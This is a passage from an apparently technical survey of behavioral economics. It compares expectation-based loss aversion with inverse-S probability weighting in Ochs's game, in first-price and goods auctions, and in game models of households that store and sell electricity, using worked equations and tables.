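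A linear gain-loss function also has a drawback, because it can imply extreme risk aversion. Masatlioglu and Raymond consider someone who becomes less risk averse as wealth rises and who always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. Under this model, at some wealth levels this person must also turn down a gamble with a 99.46% chance of winning nearly $100,000 and a 0.54% chance of losing $20,000. A curved gain-loss function can avoid this, but then no single weighting function reproduces the choices.

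The resulting curve also differs from the inverse-S curve:

| Chance of winning | Weight, L = 0.5 | Weight, L = 1 | Weight, 1992 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.026 | 0.0025 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 95% | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

All three curves underweight even and high chances of winning and are steep near certainty, which is why comparing results with expectations can produce the Allais pattern. With L = 0.5 and value that is linear in money, the model predicts both majority choices in the 1979 version, but with L = 1 it predicts the cautious option in both choices.

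Expectation-based loss aversion underweights a small chance of winning, while the inverse-S curve overweights it. The students in the 1992 experiment priced a 5% chance of $100 at $14, but the loss-aversion model gives $2.60 at L = 0.5 and 25 cents at L = 1. Masatlioglu and Raymond acknowledge that their curve conflicts with much of the evidence on probability weighting. Kőszegi and Rabin left probability weighting out for simplicity and expected some of their model's predictions about unlikely losses to be wrong as a result.

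For losses, the expectation-based model gives small chances too much weight. At L = 1, a 5% chance of losing x gets a weight of 0.0975. The model can therefore explain why people buy insurance at unfair prices, but not why they buy lottery tickets. Even for insurance, the effect may be too small. Kőszegi and Rabin describe data from Justin Sydnor on homeowners who paid about $100 a year to lower their deductible from $1,000 to $500. The chance of a claim was about 5%, so the lower deductible saved them only $25 on average. The model predicts that they would pay up to $49 at L = 1, and the 1992 weights alone predict about $56, so neither explains the $100.

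### What this does to Ochs's game

Suppose Row's choice is its own reference point and Row compares only the two pure actions. Row is indifferent when 4w(q) = w(1 − q). With L = 1, this becomes

4q² = (1 − q)²

Taking square roots gives 2q = 1 − q, so q = 1/3. If Column played left only 20% of the time, top would be worth 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 to Row and bottom would be worth 0.64. Row finds it too unpleasant to expect the 4 and usually get nothing, so Column has to play left at least a third of the time before Row is willing to play top.

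Inverse-S weighting moves play the other way, to 9%. The two effects move play in opposite directions whenever the large prize x is above 1. The odds against left are √x with expectation-based loss aversion at L = 1, x with neither effect, and x^1.64 with the 1992 weights. A game of this kind can therefore distinguish the two models, even though both can explain the Allais problem.

With L = 0.5, q is 0.26, the same as under Shalev's rule with k = 1. The two models predict identical play in this game whenever k = L/(1 − L). Ochs's Column players chose left more than 20% of the time, as both models predict. But like the models with a fixed reference point, neither explains why Row favoured top.

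### Mixed strategies and existence

The one-third figure is an equilibrium in beliefs only. When q = 1/3 and L = 1, top and bottom are each worth 0.44 to Row, but a deliberate even mix of them is worth 0.33. The mix is worth less because it adds uncertainty, and Row feels losses relative to expectations more strongly than equal gains.

Dato, Grunewald and Müller (2015), in *Expectation-Based Loss Aversion and Strategic Interaction*, prove that this reluctance to mix is general. If each choice is its own reference point, a loss-averse player will mix only between actions that give the same chances of each payoff. Row's two actions never give the same chances, so Ochs's game has no choice-acclimating equilibrium in deliberate mixes. This is the problem Crawford described, and here it arises at any degree of loss aversion. The experiment in which people liked mixtures over much of the range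 tested is therefore also evidence against this account of play.

Players behave differently if their expectations are already fixed when they act. In a personal equilibrium, expecting to play an action makes it more attractive. If Row expects to play top, missing out on the 4 would feel like a loss, so Row wants to stick with top. As a result, Row would follow through on at most one mix of the two actions. Dato and colleagues call this decisiveness. They also show that if the opponent's behaviour changes slightly, a player can usually adjust their expectations and remain willing to mix, whereas under expected utility almost any change makes one action strictly better.

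With η = 1 and λ = 2, Ochs's game has one personal equilibrium in which the players deliberately randomize, with Row playing top half the time and Column playing left 22% of the time. If Row's mix instead describes only what Column believes Row will do, Column can play left anywhere from 20% to 24% of the time, because Row would then follow through on either a plan to play top or a plan to play bottom.

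| How Row values results | Column plays left |
|---|---|
| Inverse-S weighting only | 9% |
| Reference point of 0, or the maximin rule | 20% |
| Personal equilibrium in deliberate mixes, η = 1 and λ = 2 | 22% |
| Shalev's rule or the safety level, k = 1 | 26% |
| Choice-acclimating, in beliefs, η = 1 and λ = 2 | 33% |

All lines except the first use a straight-line value function and true probabilities. The gap between 22% and 33% comes only from when players form their expectations, so a modeller who uses expectations still has to choose that timing. Researchers disagree on how to choose it. Dato and colleagues say that choice-acclimating equilibrium suits unexpected decisions, whereas Kőszegi and Rabin use it for early commitments and assume that a surprise leaves the old reference point in place.

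Dato and colleagues use the game of Chicken as an example. Two drivers head for a single-lane bridge, and each can go straight or swerve. A driver gets 3 for going straight while the other swerves, 2 if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone and 0 for a crash. Under expected utility, each driver goes straight half the time in the mixed equilibrium. With η = 1 and λ = 3, each goes straight about 40% of the time in a personal equilibrium. In the choice-acclimating case, no mixed equilibrium exists, but in a large population where each driver makes a definite choice, there is an equilibrium in which 19% go straight.

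If chance doesn't affect the payoffs and each payoff is a single amount, the pure equilibria are the same under expected utility, personal equilibrium and choice-acclimating equilibrium. They can differ when payoffs combine different things, such as money and goods. A very loss-averse player may then stick to a plan that isn't a best reply, because every alternative means losing something they had expected.

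Personal equilibria exist in every game with two players and two actions each, but Dato and colleagues leave open whether they exist in general. Choice-acclimating equilibria can fail to exist even in small games. Both kinds always exist if mixed strategies describe beliefs.

In *On the existence of personal equilibria*, Carassus and Rásonyi (2025) study a single investor who trades over several periods in a market where they can't hedge every risk, and who compares their final wealth with what their own strategy led them to expect. The paper proves that both a personal equilibrium and a preferred one exist. There can be several personal equilibria, and whether the preferred one is unique remains unknown.

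Carassus and Rásonyi's proof requires bounded price changes and a gain-loss function that is smooth at zero. The usual loss-averse function has a kink at zero because it is steeper for losses than for gains, starting from the first dollar. Carassus and Rásonyi leave such functions to future research. Their result shows that personal equilibrium is workable in realistic markets, but it doesn't cover the function used for Ochs's game above, or games between several players.

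### Do expectations set the reference point?

Early evidence suggested that people compare results with their expectations. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a study of the television show *Deal or No Deal*, in which contestants turned down better offers after a run of bad news, as if they were comparing the offers with what they had hoped to win. In a 2011 experiment, Abeler and colleagues found that people worked longer at a task when they had reason to expect higher earnings. Camerer and colleagues repeated that experiment in 2016 with a much larger sample and found only weak support for the effect.

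Other tests found no effect from changing expectations. The endowment effect is people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it, and expectations could explain it if owners expect to keep what they have. Heffetz and List, in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, tested this with a mug and a pen, varying only how likely people were to end up owning each one. They found no evidence that expectations alone could reproduce the effect. Smith (2018), in *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility*, used a lottery to change what people expected and found that it made no difference to how much they valued a good.

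Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, compared six rules for how people set their reference point, in an experiment with payments of up to a week's salary. Over 60% of people fitted one of two rules, which set the reference point at the status quo or at the largest amount they could get for sure. At most 20% used a reference point based on expectations. The experiment tested individual choices, not games, but if the same people played Ochs's game as Row, both rules would put the reference point at 0, because Row starts with nothing and has no guaranteed payoff above 0. Loss aversion would then have no effect on play.

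The equivalence with weighting makes such results harder to interpret. A person who follows the straight-line expectation model makes the same choices as one who measures outcomes from the status quo and underweights good outcomes. Baillon and colleagues estimated probability weighting along with the reference point, so some effects of expectations could appear as weighting in their estimates if the weighting curve was flexible enough. Experiments that directly change people's expectations avoid this problem.

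*De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) argues that those experiments had a different weakness, the assumption that everyone is loss averse. Gain-seeking people, who give gains more weight than equal losses, should respond to higher expectations in the opposite way from loss-averse people. If a sample contains both types, their responses can cancel out, so the average effect can disappear even when the theory is right. In earlier lottery experiments, about 22% of people were gain-seeking, and one study of the general population found up to 59%.

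Campos-Mercade and colleagues therefore measured each person's attitude first. In their experiment on work, 500 people said how many lines of blurry Greek text they would transcribe at various rates of pay, some fixed and some uncertain with the same average. They then made two further choices. In both, they had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a line. Otherwise they would receive either $20 or nothing, however much they worked. The chance of the $20 was 45% in one and 5% in the other. This difference shouldn't affect effort unless expected earnings serve as a reference point. A second experiment, with 1,024 people, used exchanges of goods.

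About a quarter of the participants in each experiment were gain-seeking. The more loss averse people were, the more strongly they responded to higher expectations in the predicted direction. Without the measure of individual attitudes, the same data would have given the theory limited or no support. These results are the best evidence so far that expectations affect reference points, and they offer a plausible reason for the earlier failures. However, gain-seeking people responded in the opposite direction, as the theory predicts, in only one of the two experiments, and the size of the responses differed from the model's predictions in both. Campos-Mercade and colleagues suggest that the status quo, attention and other influences also matter.

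Differences between players also change the prediction for Ochs's game. For a gain-seeking Row, L is negative, and the small chance of winning 4 gets extra weight. At L = −0.5, Row is indifferent when Column plays left only 16% of the time, compared with 26% at L = 0.5. Column's best choice therefore depends on Row's type, and a model that gives every Row player the average L can be wrong about both types.

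## Bidding in a first-price auction

In a first-price auction, distorted values and weights change the player's own bid, whereas in Ochs's game Row's distortions changed how Column played. Each bidder submits one sealed bid for an item. The highest bidder wins and pays that bid, and the others pay nothing. Bidders know what the item is worth to them but not what it is worth to anyone else, so a higher bid raises the chance of winning but reduces the profit from winning.

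In the simplest case, there are two bidders, each with a private value v that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without framing or probability weighting, both bid half their value in equilibrium. If the rival does so, a bid of x wins with probability 2x and earns 2x(v − x) on average, which is highest at x = v/2. With more bidders, each bids a larger share of their value, reaching three quarters when there are four.

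People in laboratories usually bid more than the equilibrium bid. The experimenter assigns each person a value and pays the winner that value minus the bid. Ratan (2010), in *Essays in Behavioral Economics*, reanalysed two well-known sets of such auctions. In the four-bidder auctions where people bid against other people, 78% to 91% of bids were above the equilibrium. These bids exceeded it by an average of about 16% in one set and 22% in the other. Economists call this overbidding, although hardly anyone bids more than the item is worth to them.

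### Bids with probability weighting only

Suppose both bidders weight their chance of winning with the same function w, and both use the same bid function B, which rises with v. A person who bids B(z), the bid meant for someone with value z, wins whenever the rival's value is below z. That has probability z, so the bid is worth

w(z)[v − B(z)]

In equilibrium, the best choice of z is the person's true value v. Setting the derivative to zero at z = v gives w′(v)[v − B(v)] = w(v)B′(v), which means that the derivative of w(v)B(v) is v·w′(v). Integrating from 0 to v gives

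B(v) = [∫₀ᵛ s·w′(s) ds] / w(v)

With undistorted probabilities, the bid is v/2, the rival's average value when that value is below v. The general formula also averages the rival's possible values below v, but weights each value s in proportion to the slope of w at s. The bid is therefore lower if w is steep at low probabilities and higher if w is steep at high probabilities.

Take the power function w(p) = p^m. The bid is then

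B(v) = v·m/(1 + m)

When m = 2, an even chance gets a weight of 0.25, and people bid two thirds of their value. For any m above 1, they overbid at every value.

Ordinary risk aversion produces the same bids. Someone who uses the true probabilities but has a utility of profit of x^(1/m) chooses the bid that maximises p·x^(1/m). Raising that expression to the power m doesn't change which bid is best, and it gives p^m·x, which is what the person with distorted weights maximises. So the two people would make the same bid against any opponent. If a person has both a power weighting function and a power utility with exponent ρ, only the ratio m/ρ affects the bid. Ochs's game had the same problem, and here more data of the same kind cannot solve it. Cox, Smith and Walker noticed the equivalence in 1985.

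### Why the inverse-S curve predicts too little

The power function with m above 1 underweights every chance of winning, whereas the usual inverse-S curve overweights small ones. Keskin (2015), in *Inverse S-shaped probability weighting functions in first-price sealed-bid auctions*, worked out what this does to bids. He integrates the formula by parts to get a more convenient version:

B(v) = v − [∫₀ᵛ w(s) ds] / w(v)

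The fraction is the profit that a winning bidder keeps. Using Prelec's function with α = 0.65, a bidder with a value of 0.20 gives their chance of winning a weight of 0.256, and the integral is 0.0343. They bid 0.20 − 0.0343/0.256, or about 0.066, compared with an equilibrium bid of 0.10 with neither effect. For a bidder with the highest value, 1, the weight is 1 and the integral is 0.471, so they bid 0.529, compared with 0.50.

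Keskin proves that some bidders with low values always underbid if everyone has the same inverse-S curve. With Prelec's function and uniformly distributed values, bidders with values above a certain threshold overbid if there are few enough bidders. He calls the curve a partial explanation of overbidding. In the example above it explains very little, because the two bid functions cross at a value of about 0.98 and only about one bidder in fifty overbids. With the 1992 formula, they also cross above 0.95.

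The fit gets worse with more bidders. With ten bidders and α = 0.67, Keskin finds that everyone underbids. That result assumes bidders distort their overall chance of winning. If they instead distort the chance of beating each rival and then multiply those distorted chances together, bidders with the highest values always overbid. With only one rival, the two methods are equivalent.

Armantier and Treich (2006), in *Overbidding in Independant Private-Values Auctions and Misperception of Probabilities*, prove that for bidders to overbid at every value, w(p)/p must rise with p. Increasing the chance of winning by 10% must therefore increase its weight by more than 10%. An inverse-S curve fails this condition at low probabilities, where a bidder who already gives a small chance too much weight sees little gain from bidding more.

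### Bids with framing only

If bidders measure gains and losses from zero profit, loss aversion has no effect. In equilibrium nobody bids above their value, so winning is a gain and losing leaves them where they started. The curvature of the value function still raises bids slightly, because an exponent of 0.88 works like mild risk aversion. The bid rises from 0.50v to v/1.88, or about 0.53v.

Loss aversion does matter if people come to expect some profit, because losing the auction then feels like a loss. Ratan subtracts a penalty proportional to the expected profit that a losing bidder misses, which gives the weighting function already derived for a choice that is its own reference point:

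w(p) = p − Lp(1 − p)

Here w(p)/p equals 1 − L + Lp, which rises with p whenever L is positive, so Armantier and Treich's condition holds and loss-averse bidders overbid at every value. At L = 1, w(p) is p², and they bid two thirds of their value. A higher bid means they pay more if they win, but it makes them less likely to lose and be disappointed, and it reduces the profit they would miss if they lost.

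Ratan also combines the two effects by applying the same distorted probability to results and expectations. At L = 1, this replaces w with w². The next table gives equilibrium bids for four values, using Prelec's weighting function with α = 0.65. The zero-profit lines use a value function with an exponent of 0.88, and the expected-profit lines use a linear one.

| Bidders' preferences include | v = 0.20 | v = 0.50 | v = 0.90 | v = 1.00 |
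|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither effect | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Weighting only | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Framing only, zero profit | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Framing only, expected profit, L = 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Framing only, expected profit, L = 1 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Both, zero profit | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Both, expected profit, L = 1 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

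The reference point affects predicted bids more than the weighting curve does. When profit is measured from zero, inverse-S weighting predicts that most people bid too little, the opposite of the usual finding. When the reference point is expected profit, the same weighting predicts that overbidding is concentrated among people with high values. Keskin notes that experiments tend to find this pattern, with bids close to the equilibrium at low values.

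### What the bids can and cannot identify

In *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) ran a simplified auction to find out why people overbid. Two bidders each drew a value of $0, $2, $4, $6, $8 or $11 and bid in whole dollars. The equilibrium bids were $0, $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5. A second treatment changed the cost of overbidding relative to underbidding. People overbid in both treatments, but more often when overbidding cost less.

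Goeree and colleagues explained the whole distribution of bids with a model in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. They then compared several reasons for overbidding. Risk aversion fitted well, with a utility exponent of about 0.45. Probability weighting also fitted well, but with a curve close to p² rather than an inverse-S. They describe probability weighting as "essentially equivalent to risk aversion" in this setting, which is consistent with the algebra, since an exponent of 0.45 corresponds to m = 2.2.

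Both estimates are hard to reconcile with choices outside auctions. A person with a utility exponent of 0.45 would value an even chance of $10 at $2.14, and one who weights probabilities by p² would value it at $2.50. The median student in the 1992 experiment valued an even chance of $100 at $36, or $3.60 for every $10. Overbidding seems to come either from stronger risk aversion than people show in simple gambles or from something other than risk aversion.

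Ratan proposes loss aversion. In the older auction data, his estimates of the loss-aversion parameter L for people bidding against other people were close to 1. In his model, this means a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain, close to the pooled estimate of 1.955 from other kinds of experiment. He allowed for power weighting at the same time and found an exponent of 1.51 for inexperienced bidders and 1.16 for experienced ones. Without loss aversion, the exponents were 3.02 and 2.32.

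The second pair of numbers is exactly double the first because, at L = 1, the overall weight is the square of the power function. An exponent of 1.51 with loss aversion therefore gives the same curve as 3.02 without it, so these bids don't show how much of the overbidding is due to loss aversion. Ratan's case depends on the match with estimates from elsewhere, and on his finding that the weighting almost disappears in the auctions where the odds were clearest. In those auctions, experienced people faced computers and knew that each one would bid three quarters of its value. The exponent fell to 1.01, so framing alone was nearly enough to explain the bids, although L was also lower in that fit and not clearly different from zero.

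### Asking people for their chances of winning

Armantier and Treich avoided the problem by asking people what they believed. They repeated the whole-dollar auction for 15 rounds with 80 volunteers at Stony Brook in New York, in groups of ten. In each round, people wrote down a bid for every value they might draw. They then estimated their chance of winning with each of six listed bids, and the more accurate member of each pair won $4.

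Bidders were much too pessimistic about their chances of winning. They thought a bid of $3 would win about 20% of the time, when it would have won 47%. For a bid of $5, they estimated 45%, and the true figure was 74%. They underestimated their chances at every bid, so their beliefs did not have an inverse-S shape. They bid only slightly more than a risk-neutral person with the same beliefs should.

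After each round, half of the groups also learned how often the listed bids would have won. People in these groups corrected their estimates, mostly within five rounds, and then lowered their bids more gradually. The next table compares the last three rounds.

| Last three rounds | No feedback on chances | Feedback on chances |
|---|---|---|
| Average bid at a value of $11 (equilibrium $5) | $6.57 | $5.29 |
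| Share bidding the equilibrium $3 at a value of $6 | 13% | 88% |
| Share bidding the equilibrium amount at every value | 4% | 42% |

This is strong evidence that mistaken beliefs cause much of the overbidding, since neither risk aversion nor loss aversion should disappear when people learn the odds. Armantier and Treich still needed some risk aversion to explain the bids, but their estimate of its coefficient fell from about 0.6 to 0.2 (a utility exponent of about 0.8) once they allowed for people's stated beliefs and for differences between people. Feedback could also have reduced overbidding more directly, by giving people a table from which they could work out the most profitable bid.

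Bids at low values are less informative. Without feedback, people with a value of $2 made the equilibrium bid 95% of the time, but only bids of $0 and $1 could earn them a profit. Rounding to whole dollars would hide the slight overbidding that most of the models predict at low values.

This result concerns beliefs. Armantier and Treich left out decision weights because they could not find an easy way to test them, but they note that such weights could add to the effect of risk aversion or partly cancel it. The table of equilibrium bids suggests that an inverse-S curve would mostly cancel it, which could make people who have learned the odds look closer to risk neutral than they are. Kantur and Keskin (2019), in *On (mis-)perception of probabilities in first-price sealed-bid auctions*, model bidders who first misjudge their chance of winning and then weight the misjudged probability. They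 report some experimental support for this model.

Crosetto, Filippin and Katuščák (2015) suggest in *Likelihood of winning and overbidding in first price auctions* that people become pessimistic, and overbid, when they feel at a disadvantage to their rivals. If so, no single weighting function would describe the same person in every auction.

### A test with computer opponents

Controlling the opponent's bids separates risk aversion from inverse-S weighting more cleanly. Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker (2022), in *Separating probability weighting and risk aversion in first-price auctions*, had 208 people in the United States bid online against a computer. The computer drew its bid at random from a range the bidders knew, between 100 and a ceiling. Each person bid at six values between 226 and 500, once with a ceiling of 300 and once with a ceiling of 400 or 500.

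A risk-neutral person should bid halfway between 100 and their value, whatever the ceiling, so someone with a value of 500 should bid 300. A risk-averse person with the same value and a utility exponent of 0.5 bids 367 when the ceiling is high, but only 300 when the ceiling is 300, because that bid already wins for certain. Inverse-S weighting predicts the opposite at some values, with people bidding less when the ceiling is higher. The weighting curve is steep near certainty, so people raise their bids to secure a sure win when the ceiling is low.

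Haruvy and colleagues counted a person as fitting a theory if no more than two of their six pairs of bids contradicted it. By this rule, 65 people fitted inverse-S weighting and 43 fitted risk aversion, including 21 who fitted both. Another 19 made the same bid under both ceilings, and the remaining 102 fitted neither theory. When no contradictions were allowed, only 30 people fitted inverse-S weighting and 16 fitted risk aversion.

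The most common pattern was a bid below 300 under the low ceiling and a higher bid under the high one. Neither theory predicts this. Haruvy and colleagues suggest that people treated the ceiling as a hint about how much to bid. The stakes were tiny, with 100 points worth 10 cents, so some of the bids that fit a theory could have been careless. The experiment is decent evidence that inverse-S weighting affects some bidders, and stronger evidence that a model with only these two causes omits something important.

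Bidders' beliefs may differ from the odds they are told. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) ran a first-price auction against a random opponent and found that people's reported beliefs were more concentrated than the distribution they had been told. A modeller who assumes that bidders accept the stated odds could mistake this difference for probability weighting.

### Risk aversion, regret and errors

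Risk aversion is the oldest explanation and does not depend on prospect theory. It predicts overbidding at every value, and Armantier and Treich still need it in their estimates after accounting for beliefs. Its weakness is that explaining the bids without accounting for beliefs requires a lot of risk aversion. Regret is another possible explanation. A person who loses to a bid below their own value may wish they had bid more, and may raise their bid in advance to avoid that feeling. Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay tested this by varying what people expected to learn after the auction. Bids rose by about 79 cents for each extra dollar of value when people expected to learn nothing, and by 87 cents when losers would learn the winning bid. The money and the odds were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence for regret. But Armantier and Treich cite repeated auctions in which people overbid less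 when they saw their rivals' highest bid each round, perhaps because it helped them judge the odds.

Errors are likely too, because they cost little. In the two-bidder auction, someone who bids two thirds of their value against a rival who bids half gives up only 11% of their average profit, as long as their value is below 0.75. However, bidding too low by the same amount costs just as much, so random errors alone don't explain why people mostly bid too high. That is why Goeree and colleagues combined errors with risk aversion. They also tried adding pleasure in winning for its own sake, which fitted significantly worse. Spite towards rivals can't be the whole explanation either, because 81% of bids were above the equilibrium even when people bid against computers in Ratan's experiment.

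### Auctions for goods

In nearly all of these experiments, the prize is money. Lange and Ratan (2010), in *Multi-dimensional reference-dependent preferences in sealed-bid auctions*, argue that this changes how loss-averse people behave. When the prize is cash, its value and the bid combine into a single amount, the profit, and bidders can be disappointed only by missing it. When the prize is a painting, losing bidders miss the painting, but the winner also loses money they had some expectation of keeping.

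Suppose people feel both kinds of loss with the same strength L. For a bid x with a chance p of winning, the two auctions are worth

money: p(v − x) − Lp(1 − p)(v − x)

goods: p(v − x) − Lp(1 − p)(v + x)

The only difference is the sign in the last bracket. A higher bid reduces the profit that could be missed in the money auction, but increases the payment that could be felt as a loss in the goods auction. With two bidders and uniform values, the equilibrium bid for a good at L = 1 is 2v²/(3(2 − v)). Someone with a value of 0.50 bids 0.11, compared with 0.33 in a money auction and 0.25 with neither effect.

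A second effect dominates at the highest values. People who are very likely to win expect to get the painting, and they bid more to make sure of it. Someone with a value of 1 bids 0.67 in either kind of auction. Bidders switch from underbidding to overbidding at a value of 6/7 for any L up to 1, so loss aversion would lower most people's bids in a goods auction. More rivals would strengthen this effect, since each person would be less likely to win.

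Lange and Ratan warn that the overbidding found with cash prizes may weaken or reverse when people bid for things they want to keep. A seller who used laboratory results to set a reserve price could therefore expect higher bids than people actually make. Lange and Ratan do not claim that loss aversion is the only cause of overbidding.

Their model also makes a prediction for second-price (Vickrey) auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In the standard theory, people should bid what the item is worth to them, however many rivals they have. Loss aversion doesn't change this when the prize is money. But *Loss Aversion and Competition in Vickrey Auctions* points out that bids for real objects should vary with the number of rivals, because competition changes how much a bidder expects to win. Researchers can test this by adding rivals and comparing bids for cash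 prizes with bids for objects, without estimating anyone's weighting function.

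## Households that store and sell electricity

In the auctions, a modeller could add either effect to the same game and compare the bids. The effects are harder to compare in published models of household electricity, because many of these models include only one. They cover homes with batteries, and often solar panels, that can both buy and sell power. Two of the models, from overlapping teams of engineers, describe different games, one with probability weighting and the other with framing.

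### Charging or selling alongside a neighbour

*Integrating Energy Storage into the Smart Grid* models two households with batteries on a grid where the other customers make no decisions. Each household can charge, which means buying D kilowatt-hours (kWh) from the power company, or sell the S kWh it has stored. Without losses in the power lines, a household's payoff is

charging: −cD − β(G − Ĝ)²

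selling: bS − β(G − Ĝ)²

Here c is the company's price per kWh, b is the household's selling price, and G is the amount of power the company has to generate. Ĝ is the normal amount, when every customer draws power. The last term is a penalty for moving generation away from normal, and β sets its size. It applies to both households, whichever of them caused the change. The formula includes no value for the energy a household buys, so a household's only reason to charge its storage is to keep the penalty down.

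In the main example, household 1 can buy 20 kWh or sell 10, and household 2 can buy 15 or sell 5. β is 0.0018, and the company's price works out at $0.10 whenever at least one household charges. If both sell at $0.07 per kWh, household 1's payoffs in dollars are:

| | Household 2 charges | Household 2 sells |
|---|---|---|
| Household 1 charges | −2.00 | −2.72 |
| Household 1 sells | −0.92 | −3.80 |

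Each household wants to sell if the other charges and to charge if the other sells, so the game resembles Chicken. It has two pure equilibria, in which one household sells and the other charges, and one mixed equilibrium, in which both randomise. The paper proves that there is exactly one mixed equilibrium if b lies within a certain range. At the bottom of the range, selling is only just better than charging when the other household charges, and at the top, selling is only just worse than charging when the other household sells. With these numbers, any price up to about $0.18 is within this range.

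All the paper's results concern the mixed equilibrium. If one household always sold and the other always charged, probability weighting would have no effect.

### Why the predictions cross

Each household weights the probabilities of its neighbour's actions with Prelec's function, and leaves its own probabilities undistorted. If household 2 charges with probability p, household 1 is indifferent when

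w(p) / w(1 − p) = (1.78 − 10b) / (0.38 + 10b)

At b = $0.07 the right-hand side equals 1, so p is one half with or without weighting. At lower selling prices the right-hand side is above 1, so household 2 has to charge more than half the time. Prelec's curve is fairly flat in the middle, so p has to move further from one half to produce the same ratio of weights. Weighting therefore raises household 2's chance of charging at selling prices below $0.07 and lowers it at prices above that.

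The paper reports the same crossing for household 2. For household 1, the same calculation gives $0.06. The published simulations, which include line losses, give about $0.05 in the original paper and $0.045 in Saad and colleagues' later account of the same example.

Each crossing is the price at which household 2 is equally likely to charge or sell. In equilibrium, as in Ochs's game, household 2's probabilities are those that keep household 1 indifferent, so they depend on household 1's weighting. Both papers instead explain the crossings by attitudes to risk, saying that households are cautious when selling brings in little and sell aggressively once it brings in more. That explanation doesn't fit the equilibrium.

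Most published results use α = 0.25, which distorts probabilities much more than α = 0.65, the value that roughly matches the 1992 curve. The next table shows how often household 2 charges under each assumption, without line losses. In the framing columns, household 1 has a straight-line value function with λ = 2.25 and a reference point of $2, the amount it pays when both households charge.

| Selling price | Neither effect | Weighting, α = 0.25 | Weighting, α = 0.65 | Framing only | Framing and weighting, α = 0.65 |
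|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 59% | 76% | 62% | 77% | 85% |
| $0.07 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 69% | 76% |
| $0.09 | 41% | 24% | 38% | 61% | 64% |

At α = 0.65, weighting alone moves the prediction by only about three percentage points. Framing moves it much more, and in the same direction at all three prices. A loss-averse household 1 dislikes the case where both sell, so it will risk selling only if household 2 charges more often. With framing included, household 2 charges more often than expected utility predicts at each of these prices, and the crossing at $0.07 disappears.

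The point where the predictions cross also depends on which version of prospect theory the modeller uses. The paper weights each probability separately, as in the original 1979 version. If household 1 measures its payoffs from zero, all four in the example are losses, and the cumulative version gives them different weights. With those weights, the predictions would cross where household 2 sells 37% of the time, at a price of about $0.04.

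### What the company would earn

When the households charge more, the company sells them more power. With α = 0.25, its revenue from the two households is higher than expected utility predicts when their selling price is below about $0.06, and lower when it is above that. The paper therefore suggests that the company keep the selling price below $0.06.

It also calculates what the company should charge. To bring the two households' average load down to about 10 kWh, the company would have to raise its minimum price to about $0.077 under expected utility, but only to about $0.06 with weighting. To keep their load at 23 kWh, it could charge $0.035 under expected utility and about $0.047 with weighting.

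This advice depends heavily on α. At a selling price of $0.05 and without line losses, the company collects $1.94 from the two households under expected utility, $2.00 with α = 0.65 and $2.28 with α = 0.25. These amounts are revenue before subtracting what the power costs the company.

*Load Shifting in the Smart Grid* (Wang, Saad and colleagues, 2015) applies probability weighting to a related game. Customers choose when to join a scheme that moves some of their electricity use to later hours, and each customer's bill depends on the others' choices. In an example from Saad and colleagues, 65.7% of the load at 7 p.m. stays outside the scheme under expected utility. With weighting, the share is lower if α is above 0.56 and higher if α is below it.

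Saad and colleagues suggest that severe distortion may be one reason so few customers have joined such schemes. Their own threshold makes this doubtful, since with an α of 0.65, weighting would slightly increase participation.

### Selling today or waiting for tomorrow's price

The second model is by El Rahi, Etesami and colleagues (2017), in *Managing Price Uncertainty in Prosumer-Centric Energy Trading*. It is a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game. The power company moves first and announces a base price. Each household then chooses an amount x to trade, which is positive if it buys and negative if it sells. Everyone trades at the same price:

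price today = base price + k × (total bought − total sold)

The constant k is positive, so the price rises when households buy more. A household's profit is

−(price today) × x + (energy left in storage) × (future price)

The energy left in storage is what the household had already stored, plus its solar output and x, minus its own use. Households don't know the future price, which is equally likely to be anywhere in a fixed range. The company uses the wholesale market to cover the difference between what households buy and what they sell. It chooses the base price that maximizes its profit, given how households will respond.

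Under expected utility, a household cares only about the average future price. El Rahi and colleagues prove that the households' game then has exactly one equilibrium for each base price, unlike the electricity coordination game in *How Irrationality Shapes Nash Equilibria*. If the others buy one more kWh in total, a household's best response is to buy half a kWh less, because their purchases raise the price.

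El Rahi and colleagues then add framing but leave the probabilities undistorted. Each household compares its profit with a reference point R, the profit it has come to expect based on past trades and its hopes for future ones.

Suppose a household has 10 kWh to spare. It can sell today at $0.10 per kWh or wait until tomorrow, when the price is equally likely to be $0.05 or $0.17. Selling today brings in $1.00 and waiting brings in $1.10 on average, so a household that maximizes its average revenue waits. The next table gives the value of each option with a linear value function and λ = 2.25.

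| Reference point | Value of selling today | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Wait |
| $1.00 | 0 | −0.21 | Sell |
| $1.70 | −1.58 | −1.35 | Wait |

Loss aversion changes the choice only at the $1.00 reference point, where waiting could lead to a gain or a loss. In this example, the household sells if its reference point is between $0.66 and $1.34.

### When an equilibrium exists

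The same logic lies behind the conditions for an equilibrium with framing. El Rahi and colleagues assume a straight-line value function on each side of R and prove that the households have an equilibrium in three cases:

- Every trade open to a household gives a profit above R, even at the lowest future price.
- Every trade gives a profit below R, even at the highest future price.
- Every trade gives a loss at the lowest price and a gain at the highest, and there is a limit on how much the household can buy.

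In the first two cases, households behave as they would under expected utility. The third case needs the extra limit because the proof requires each household's value to be concave in x, and loss aversion can make it non-concave.

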